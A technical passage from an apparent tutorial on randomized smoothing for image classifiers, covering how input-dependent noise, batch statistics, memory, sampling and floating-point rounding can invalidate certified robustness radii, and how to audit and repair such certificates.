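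When a batch mixes images from several users, an attacker can also target the prediction for x by changing other images in the batch. The certificate for x doesn't cover this attack, because it only covers changes to x itself. Test-time adaptation methods, which adjust a network to incoming images, often use batch statistics, and several papers attack them this way. The attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) computes its loss only on the victim images but can lower that loss by changing other images in the batch, because those images alter the shared mean and variance.

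The proposed remedies reduce the danger but do not remove it. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) mixes the batch statistics with those from training. With a weight of 0.6 on the training statistics, 20 malicious images succeeded about 20% of the time against adversarially robust models, but more malicious images could still succeed with high probability. *MedBN* (2024) replaces the batch mean with the median. If 64 images have channel averages near 0 and an attacker replaces one with an image that averages 32, the mean rises to 0.5 while the median barely moves. Using the median made every adaptation method in the study more robust, but f still depends on the batch, so the theorem does not apply. An attacker cannot change statistics that were computed on a private adaptation set and frozen in advance.

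### A noise level chosen for each input

Auto-Noise, the method of Nandy and colleagues, certifies each image at whichever of eight noise levels gave the largest radius in a short trial. The levels are σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.37, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.87 and 1.0. Each trial uses only 1,000 noisy copies, so it underestimates every radius, but Nandy and colleagues argue that the comparison between levels is still fair.

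The trouble is that x and x + δ can select different levels. In this invented example, δ has norm 0.3, we know the probabilities exactly, and the other six levels give smaller radii:

| Input | Result at σ = 0.5 | Result at σ = 1.0 | Auto-Noise returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | "cat", p_A = 0.90, radius 0.64 | "dog", p_A = 0.66, radius 0.41 | "cat" with radius 0.64 |
| x + δ | "cat", p_A = 0.76, radius 0.35 | "dog", p_A = 0.70, radius 0.52 | "dog" with radius 0.52 |

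Every certificate in the two middle columns is correct for a classifier that always uses that column's noise level. The combined system's certificate is wrong, because the system certifies "cat" up to distance 0.64 but switches to "dog" at distance 0.3. With BatchNorm adaptation, f also changes with σ, because each noise level has its own statistics.

The proof breaks at the density ratio. With noise level σ₀ at x and σ₁ at x + δ, the ratio at a point z is

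(σ₀/σ₁)^d · exp( ‖z − x‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x − δ‖²/(2σ₁²) )

When the noise levels are equal, the ‖z − x‖² terms cancel and only the position along δ matters, so the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary. When the levels differ, the terms remain and the boundary is a sphere, as Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) show in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*.

This matters a lot in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the length of the noise is about 27.7 ± 0.35 at σ = 0.5 and about 55.4 at σ = 1.0. A classifier could tell the two noise levels apart almost perfectly by length, even without an adversarial perturbation.

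Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far the noise level may fall. If σ₁/σ₀ is below the following value, the votes at x cannot certify x + δ, however small δ is:

| Top-class probability at x | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

The last row corresponds to a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies. The two closest levels in Auto-Noise, 0.67 and 0.75, have a ratio of 0.893, which is too low for CIFAR-10 even with a unanimous vote. Certifying a useful distance requires ratios closer to 1.

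The votes at all eight levels can justify a smaller radius. For any label at a fixed noise level σ, moving the image changes the score σΦ⁻¹(p) by at most the distance moved. Auto-Noise in effect returns the label with the highest score at any level. If we knew the probabilities exactly, the prediction would stay the same within a radius of half the gap between this label's best score and the best score of any other label. In the example, that radius is (0.64 − 0.41)/2, or about 0.11. With sampled votes, we would need confidence bounds at every level, which Auto-Noise does not compute.

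### A label from one network and a certificate for another

Nandy and colleagues take the predicted label from the original network and use the adapted one only for the certificate. They do this to keep the accuracy on clean images and the resistance to known attacks that earlier papers reported for the original network, since heavy noise lowers both.

With this design, the proof still holds as long as the statistics and σ are fixed, and the certificate guarantees that the adapted smoothed classifier keeps its label within R. But the user receives the original network's label, and the theorem does not guarantee that this label stays the same at x + δ, even if the two classifiers agree at x. An attack on the original network may therefore succeed well inside the certified radius.

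The two classifiers also often disagree at x. Before adaptation, the ImageNet network trained with an ℓ2 bound of 3 has an accuracy of 59.8% on clean images. The adapted smoothed classifier reaches 50.2% at σ = 0.5, on a smaller set of test images. For roughly one image in ten, then, the original network is right while the smoothed classifier is wrong or abstains. The 59.8% and the certified accuracies belong to different classifiers, so it would be a mistake to quote them as properties of one.

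The simplest remedy is to return the smoothed classifier's label. A user who wants to keep the original network can run both and return a label only when they agree. The smoothed label stays the same within the certified radius, so, apart from sampling error, an attacker could force an abstention but not a different label. Both options require a majority vote over noisy copies of every query.

### Choosing the noise level safely

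The safest choice is one σ for all inputs, selected on separate validation images. The user picks the radius that matters, compares certified accuracy at that radius across several values of σ, adapts the network to the best one, and freezes everything before testing. Sun and colleagues' method varies σ and still satisfies the theorem, because it certifies the choice of σ along with the label.

Súkeník and colleagues let σ vary between inputs, but require that log σ change by at most r per unit of distance. To certify a radius R, they check the smallest and largest σ allowed at distance R, which are σ·exp(−rR) and σ·exp(rR). They increase σ with the average distance from the input to its 20 nearest training images, because they assume that isolated images lie far from a decision boundary.

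The theory allows σ to vary very little. With r = 0.01, it can change by only about 1% over a distance of 1. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method certified more images than a fixed σ at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because the drop at the ceiling was less sudden, but it generally did worse at 0.5. Differences in clean accuracy were not statistically significant. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet.

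### Remembering earlier answers

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ for each image by gradient ascent on the certified radius. They recognise that this alone breaks the guarantee, so they store every certified input with its label and region. For a new input, the system computes a label and radius in the usual way and compares them with the stored ones:

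1. If no region with a different label overlaps the new one, it stores the result unchanged.
2. If the new input lies inside an earlier region with a different label, it returns the earlier label and shrinks the new region to fit inside the earlier one.
3. If the new input lies outside such a region but the two regions overlap, it keeps the new label and shrinks the new region until they no longer overlap.

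For a network trained with Gaussian augmentation, this raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8%. The average time to certify an image rose from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 109.5 to 136 seconds on ImageNet. Storage grows with every query, and the system has to compare each new input with all the stored ones. A million ImageNet inputs, kept as 32-bit numbers, would take about 600 GB.

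The answers also depend on the order of the queries, as Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge. In the cat and dog example, if x arrives first, the system stores "cat" with radius 0.64 and later returns "cat" for x + δ. If x + δ arrives first, the system stores "dog" with radius 0.52 and later returns "dog" for the unaltered x. The memory keeps answers consistent only after the first query, so an attacker who submits x + δ before anyone has submitted x still gets "dog". A certificate computed in a laboratory by querying x first therefore does not cover the usual attack.

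Alfarra and colleagues never found overlapping regions with different labels in their experiments, so the memory did not change any of their results. They suggest this is partly because the distances between images are much larger than the certified radii. The finding is therefore weak evidence of security, since an attacker chooses a point close to the image.

### Adaptive Randomized Smoothing

Lyu and colleagues found a way to adapt to the input itself without storing past queries. Their method, Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, applies differential privacy to a classifier that works in several steps. Each step receives the image only through fresh Gaussian noise, and the results of earlier steps may decide what a later one does. With noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, the usual radius formula holds for a combined level σ given by

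1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_k²

For example, two steps with a noise level of 0.707 each have a combined level of 0.5. Averaging two ordinary noisy copies at 0.707 also gives a noise level of 0.5, so letting the second step depend on the first doesn't lower the combined level any further.

The formula also rules out simply adding Auto-Noise to each vote as an earlier step, because its 8,000 trial copies alone would lower the combined level to about 0.003 and leave almost no radius.

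Lyu and colleagues use two steps against attacks that change every pixel value by a limited amount (ℓ∞). Each vote works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image, and let a small network turn the result into a mask with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel.
2. Multiply the original image by the mask and add fresh noise, with less noise when the mask hides more of the image.
3. Combine the two noisy images, giving more weight to the less noisy one at each pixel, and classify the result.

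The second step needs less noise because masking shrinks the attack. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and sets the rest to zero, the largest possible ℓ2 norm of an ℓ∞ attack halves, so the noise can be halved too. The theorem also covers ℓ2 attacks, but this masking design does not improve ℓ2 certificates because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation on the pixels that the mask keeps.

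To test the mask, Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images on larger background photographs. The table shows accuracy at radius 0 for σ = 1.0, averaged over three training runs:

| Width of the whole image | 32 (no background) | 48 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ, no mask | 48.0% | 42.5% | 41.3% | 33.8% |
| Slowly varying σ | 44.6% | 34.1% | 26.5% | 10.4% |
| Adaptive Randomized Smoothing | 49.3% | 47.6% | 50.4% | 56.3% |

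The test used only 200 images, so the 1.3-point gain without a background could be chance, but the gain at width 96 is far too large to be. The backgrounds were designed to be irrelevant, which favours a method that can hide them. On CelebA photographs, where the task was to tell whether a mouth was slightly open, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 rose from 45.0% to 79.3% for changes of up to 0.004 per pixel, or about one level out of 255. The gain was much smaller on unmodified ImageNet images, from 48.9% to 50.5% at a per-pixel radius of 0.001. Certifying a 32 × 32 image took about 26 seconds instead of 12.

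By the same accounting, the certificate would also hold for a model that estimates its BatchNorm statistics from one noisy copy of the input and then votes on a second copy. Lyu and colleagues do not test this, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

### Auditing a claimed certificate

These checks find most violations in an adapted model:

1. Compare the weights and stored BatchNorm statistics before and after certification. They should be identical.
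2. Save some noisy copies of one image and classify them alone, then in batches with other images. Each copy should get the same label, apart from rare rounding effects.
3. Search the code for anything computed from the test image before the noise is added, such as σ, a mask or new statistics. The radius formula must account for it.
4. Run the whole system on x and on several nearby images, and log the noise level and the statistics file for each. A difference rules out the standard certificate, but finding none does not prove that σ is constant throughout the ball.
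5. Trace the label that the user receives. It should come from a vote with the same frozen network and the same σ as the certificate.
6. Find out who could add images to the adaptation set, and when the statistics were frozen.
7. If the system stores earlier answers, submit x + δ to a fresh copy that has never received x.

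## Why certified accuracy is a lower bound

The robust accuracy of g at radius r is the share of test images x that g labels correctly under every perturbation of ℓ2 norm below r. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Certified accuracy is normally lower, partly because the proof uses only the label probabilities at x and partly because CERTIFY estimates those probabilities conservatively.

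### What the label probabilities leave open

The radius formula is tight when only p_A and p_B are known. Cohen and colleagues prove this for p_A + p_B ≤ 1 by constructing, for every perturbation δ longer than R, a base classifier that matches these probabilities but whose smoothed label changes at x + δ.

For the cat picture, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.87 and p_B = 0.09, this worst-case classifier's output depends only on how far a noisy copy lies from the image in the direction of δ. It returns "cat" up to a distance of 0.563, "dog" from 0.670 onwards, and some third label in between. The certified radius of 0.617 is the midpoint of these distances. Once the perturbation moves the centre of the noise past the midpoint, the centre is closer to the "dog" region than to the "cat" region, so "dog" gets more votes.

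Each direction of δ has its own worst-case classifier, and a real network need not resemble any of them. The certificate is exact for a two-class linear classifier, f(x) = sign(wᵀx + b). Smoothing does not change its labels, because the noise around x always falls more often on the side of the boundary where x lies. The top-class probability is

p_A = Φ( |wᵀx + b| / (σ‖w‖) )

so σΦ⁻¹(p_A) equals |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖, the true distance to the boundary. For an input at distance 1, p_A is 0.977 with σ = 0.5 and 0.841 with σ = 1, and the certified radius is 1 in both cases.

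For other classifiers the certificate can be as loose as one likes. Cohen and colleagues show this with inputs that are single numbers and σ = 1. Their base classifier returns label −1 between −t and t and label 1 everywhere else, where

t = −Φ⁻¹(Φ(τ)/2)

and τ is any positive number. For τ = 0.1, t is about 0.61. Around the input 0, noise lands outside the interval with probability 0.54, so g returns 1 with a certified radius of Φ⁻¹(0.54), or 0.1.

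The probability of label 1 rises as the input moves away from 0, because an interval of fixed width captures the most noise when the noise is centred on it. It is 0.70 at an input of 1 and 0.92 at 2. The smoothed classifier therefore returns 1 everywhere, and its true radius at 0 is infinite. A smaller τ would make the certificate even smaller.

Another base classifier, which returns 1 up to 0.1 and −1 beyond it, also gives label 1 a probability of 0.54 at the input 0, but its smoothed label does change at 0.1. No number of votes at 0 can distinguish the two classifiers, so a valid certificate has to use the smaller radius for both.

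### What the estimation procedure loses

CERTIFY reduces the radius further by setting p_B to 1 − p_A. Suppose σ = 0.5, the top label has a probability of 0.6 and every other label has at most 0.1. The general formula gives a radius of 0.38, while CERTIFY's formula gives 0.13. If the top label has a probability of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2, the general formula gives 0.15, but CERTIFY abstains.

Cohen and colleagues chose this shortcut because the votes that don't go to the top label usually go to one runner-up, in which case the shortcut barely lowers the radius. It also requires only one confidence bound, which keeps the statistics simple. However, bounding every label separately would lower the radius only slightly. With 1,000 labels and 100,000 copies, each bound could have a failure probability of 0.000001, and the radius in the first example would then be about 0.37 instead of 0.38.

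The finite number of copies lowers the radius again. For that example, if the observed vote shares equal the true probabilities, the losses are:

| Information used | Radius |
|---|---|
| Exact p_A and p_B | 0.38 |
| Exact p_A, with p_B set to 1 − p_A | 0.13 |
| 100,000 copies | 0.12 |
| 1,000 copies | 0.06 |
| 100 copies | abstains |

With 100,000 noisy copies, most of the loss here comes from the treatment of the other labels. When the vote is nearly unanimous, most of the loss comes from the finite sample size, because the number of copies limits how large the certified radius can be.

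Abstentions lower certified accuracy even at radius 0. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, CERTIFY returned the correct label for 67% of images, and PREDICT with 10,000 noisy copies of each image did so for 69%. If both figures come from the same images, requiring more than half the votes instead of a clear lead lowers accuracy by roughly two points.

### Attacks give an upper bound

An attack that changes the label of g proves that g is not robust at that distance, but a failed attack proves nothing. Apart from sampling errors in the certificates, this gives

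certified accuracy at r ≤ robust accuracy at r ≤ accuracy under attack at r

Only images that g labels correctly but that have no certificate at r need attacking. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network with σ = 0.25 has 67% accuracy at radius 0 and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The images to attack are therefore the remaining 18%, or 90 of the 500. If, hypothetically, an attack changed the label for 40 of them, the robust accuracy would lie between 49% and 59%.

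An attack counts as successful only if a vote at x + δ confirms it. If the votes there are too close for PREDICT to return a class, the image should count as unbroken, because counting it as broken could make the upper bound too low.

Cohen and colleagues tested how loose their certificates were by attacking the smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 beyond each image's certified radius R. They used α = 0.01 and attacked only images with a correct certificate. The attack took 20 steps of length 0.1, each in the direction that most increased the average loss over 1,000 noisy copies, and projected the result back onto the permitted ball whenever it left. It found an adversarial example for 17% of the images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R.

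So for just over half of the images, the true radius is less than twice the certified one. For the other 47%, either the true radius is at least twice the certified one or the attack was too weak. Cohen and colleagues point out that their attack maximised the average loss rather than directly trying to make another label win the vote. The SmoothAdv attack uses a loss better suited to changing the winning label.

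Attacks also help in comparing classifiers. A higher certified accuracy does not prove greater robustness, because both figures are lower bounds and one network may be easier to certify. Cohen and colleagues provided stronger evidence by attacking an undefended, clean-trained network of the same architecture. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was well above that network's accuracy under attack. Because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, this shows that the smoothed classifier is more robust at the radius tested.

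The same test would strengthen the evidence for BatchNorm adaptation. The adapted CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 bound of 3 has a certified accuracy of 37.4% at radius 1.0. If an attack reduced the unadapted smoothed classifier's accuracy below 37.4% at the same radius, it would prove that adaptation had improved the classifier's robustness as well as its certified accuracy.

### Certifying with a second noise distribution

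To certify a larger radius for the same g, one needs more information about f than its votes at one noise distribution. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, get it from a second set of noisy copies, drawn from a different distribution around the same image. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the probability of the top label under the usual noise.
2. Estimate its probability under a second distribution, such as the same noise restricted to vectors no longer than some length T.
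3. Among all base classifiers that match both probabilities, find the one that does worst at x + δ.
4. Return the largest distance at which even that classifier keeps the label.

The second sample rules out many of the worst cases. In the example with single numbers, restricting the noise to lengths up to 0.61 would give every copy the label −1. The usual sample shows that −1 has a total probability of 0.46, which is exactly the probability of noise that short. So f must return −1 inside the interval and 1 outside it, and the certified radius becomes infinite. Li and colleagues prove that for two labels, one suitable second distribution is always enough to find the exact radius. But that distribution has to cover exactly the region where f returns one of the labels, and nobody knows this region for a neural network.

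They therefore restrict the noise to a ball around the image, which suits networks that make few mistakes under weak noise. Suppose a two-label classifier correctly labels every noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image whose noise norm is below the 80th percentile, and mislabels the rest. Its top-class probability is 0.8, so the usual certified radius is 0.84σ.

The true radius is much larger, at about 8σ. Moving the image by δ raises the average squared distance from the original image to a noisy copy by ‖δ‖². With 3,072 pixel values, this squared distance has a standard deviation of about 78σ², so the correct label keeps its majority until ‖δ‖² reaches about 0.84 × 78σ², or 66σ². In a sample containing only short noise, every copy would get the correct label, and that result together with the 0.8 would justify the 8σ radius.

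Li and colleagues prove a general result for networks that make no mistakes within such a ball. It uses generalized Gaussian noise, whose density has an extra factor of ‖ε‖^(−2k). With k close to d/2, the lengths of the noise vectors vary widely, whereas ordinary Gaussian noise vectors all have nearly the same length. For a sufficiently large number of pixel values d, the certified radius is at least

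0.02σ√d

This comes to 1.1σ for a CIFAR-10-sized image and 7.8σ for an ImageNet-sized one. The ImageNet figure is about twice the usual ceiling with 100,000 noisy copies. But the theorem assumes exact probabilities, and no finite sample can show that a network makes no mistakes within the ball.

Li and colleagues report consistently larger certified radii than the standard method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 copies. Earlier methods used the size of the gradient as the extra information, but Li and colleagues consider that improvement marginal and note that it takes many samples. More recently, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* uses a linear approximation as the extra information.

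A network with BatchNorm must use the same frozen statistics for both samples. If the user re-estimated the statistics for each distribution, the two probabilities would belong to different base classifiers, and combining them would prove nothing.

### False certificates from sampling

Reported certified accuracy is not strictly a lower bound, because each certificate can be wrong with probability up to α. With α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5 on 500 images and at most 10 on 10,000. The actual number is usually much smaller, because most images that are not robust at radius r fall far short of being certified at that radius.

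Cohen and colleagues derive a strict version. Suppose Y of m test images have the correct label and a certified radius above r. Each image on which g is not really correct and robust enters this count with probability at most α. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent variables can exceed its mean, then limits the number of false entries. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

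robust accuracy at r ≥ [ Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ] / (1 − α)

With α = ρ = 0.001, a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images becomes a strict lower bound of 48.0%. On 10,000 images, 43% becomes 42.8%. The bound applies only to the images tested, so it does not account for the sampling error of the test set.

The inequality requires independent errors, so it does not hold if the user certifies every image with the same noise vectors. The user can instead divide the failure probability among the images. With α = 0.000002 for each of 500 images, all 500 certificates hold with probability at least 99.9%, even if the errors are dependent. This lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

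### How rounding can produce false certificates

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round every result to a fixed number of digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a base classifier whose output depends on this rounding. The classifier takes a single pixel value x, subtracts a constant a, adds a back, and returns label 1 if the result is exactly x.

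For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a is 0.824. Adding noise of 0.0123 to a pixel of value a gives 0.8363, which the computer stores as 0.836. Subtracting a gives 0.012, and adding it back gives 0.836 again, so the label is 1. If the pixel was 0 instead, the noisy value is 0.0123. Subtracting a gives −0.8117, stored as −0.812, and adding a back gives 0.012 instead of 0.0123, so the label is 0. The last digits of a noisy value can therefore show which pixel value it came from, however large the noise.

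Voráček and Hein ran this classifier with a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5. At a pixel value of 210/255, all 100,000 noisy copies got label 1. This gave a certified radius of 1.26 with a simple confidence bound and would give 1.9 with the Clopper-Pearson bound. At a pixel value of 0, which is 0.82 away and so inside the certified radius, 46% of the copies got label 1, so the smoothed label was 0. The code uses NumPy's default 64-bit numbers, so switching from 32 to 64 bits would not fix the problem.

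The effect is far stronger in images, because a classifier can check every pixel. Voráček and Hein estimate that two CIFAR-10 images differing by at most two levels per pixel can have almost no noisy copies in common after rounding. If at least half of the 3,072 values each have a 99% chance of being compatible with both images, the chance that all of them are compatible is only 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million. In exact arithmetic, the two distributions of noisy copies would overlap heavily, as the proof requires.

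They used this to build a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sorted into two classes, even though every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could attach such a classifier to an ordinary network and activate it only near known test images. The product would then get excellent certificates from an inspector who used those images, and behave normally everywhere else.

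Rounding the noisy image to a coarser scale before it enters the network removes most of the leaked digits, but some values lie so close to a rounding boundary that a tiny error could still change how they round. Voráček and Hein roughly estimate that about 0.3% of noisy CIFAR-10 copies and 14% of noisy ImageNet copies contain such a value. Counting all these copies as errors would limit p_A on ImageNet to 0.86, and so the radius to 1.08σ. Coarser rounding also does not fix the rounding errors made by the routine that generates the Gaussian noise.

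Their full repair avoids adding real-valued noise at all:

1. Treat pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and define the noisy pixel as the Gaussian value rounded to the nearest whole number within a wide range.
2. Compute the probability of each whole number to high precision.
3. Draw random 64-bit integers and use these probabilities to convert them into whole-number noise.
4. Add the noise to the pixels, which is exact for whole numbers, and clip the result to the range.

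The rounding counts as part of f, so the usual theorem applies. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image, the probability that any value is wrong is below 4 in a million. In the example with a = 210/255, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which is consistent with the other label at 0.82.

For ordinary networks, the repair changes certified accuracy very little. Voráček and Hein found differences of at most 0.4 percentage points on 500 CIFAR-10 images at four noise levels. The repair increased the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 9.82 seconds to 9.87 seconds when they reused the same noise for every image, and to 31.7 seconds when they drew fresh noise each time.

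Rounding inside the network, including in BatchNorm layers with frozen statistics, does not invalidate the certificate, because it is also part of f. But the theorem requires that f's output not depend on earlier calls, as Voráček and Hein stress. A base classifier that returned 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards could easily get false certificates.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attack the computed radius instead. They move from the image towards the decision boundary by the certified radius, then search many neighbouring floating-point values for one that changes the label. Their weaker test counts a label change as a success if the computed length of the perturbation is at most the radius. The stricter test uses an upper bound on the true length. Against linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rate was 23.24%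 in the weaker test and 0.16% in the stricter one, so most successes depended on rounding in the measured length.

Jin and colleagues report success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing on MNIST with α = 0.1%, in the weaker test. Rounding alone probably doesn't explain this. The Clopper-Pearson bound usually shortens a smoothed radius by far more than a rounding error, whereas a certificate for a linear classifier has no safety margin, so an error in the last digit can break it. Another possible cause is that the top label leads by very few votes near the edge of the radius, so a finite vote can return the wrong label even though g's prediction has not changed. Testing the successful examples with PREDICT, which abstains in such cases, would separate the two causes.

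Jin and colleagues fix this with interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range guaranteed to contain the true value and returns the lower end of the radius's range. This reduced the success rate against random linear classifiers to zero. Subtracting a small constant from every radius instead would be unsafe, because rounding errors can grow with the number of operations. For randomized smoothing, interval arithmetic could make the radius calculation safe, but the votes would still need Voráček and Hein's repair.

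### Guaranteeing an answer as well as a label

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier g's accuracy under attack, but an attacker may still be able to make PREDICT abstain inside the certified radius. A user who counts such abstentions as failures needs a stricter measure.

A top-class probability of 0.75 is usually enough for PREDICT to return that class with 100 noisy copies. The probability is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.75 up to distance r if the certified radius is at least r + 0.674σ. The accuracy with this margin is therefore the ordinary certified accuracy at r + 0.674σ, which can be read from the existing curve. For Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy is 43% at radius 0.5 and about 28% at radius 0.84, which includes the margin.

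### Perturbations, data and classifiers outside the guarantee

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers attacks that change all d pixel values only if each change is at most R/√d. According to Li and colleagues, certified ℓ2 radii are similar for small and large images, so this bound shrinks as images grow. Several groups have proved that the shrinking bound is a limitation of certificates based on p_A alone. The classifier may be more robust to such attacks than the certificate shows.

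Changes that look harmless can also be large in the ℓ2 norm. Suppose neighbouring CIFAR-10 pixels have a variance of 0.061 and the invented correlation of 0.95 used earlier. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel then changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about 4.3, which is larger than any radius that 100,000 copies can certify with σ = 1.0.

A certificate from CERTIFY is valid for any image, including one from a new source such as a different camera, but certified accuracy is an average over a particular test set. If f is less reliable under noise on the new images, their certified accuracy may be far lower, and the old figure is not a lower bound for them. BatchNorm statistics estimated on the old images may add to the drop. Without labels, one can still measure how often CERTIFY abstains on the new images and how large the radii are. A clear fall in the radii is a reason to label a sample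 and measure certified accuracy again.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier f can disagree with g even at the certified input. In the one-dimensional example, f returns −1 at the input 0 while g returns 1, and f changes its label at a distance of 0.61 while g never does. The certified accuracy of g therefore doesn't apply to a system that saves time by skipping the vote and running f once on the clean image.
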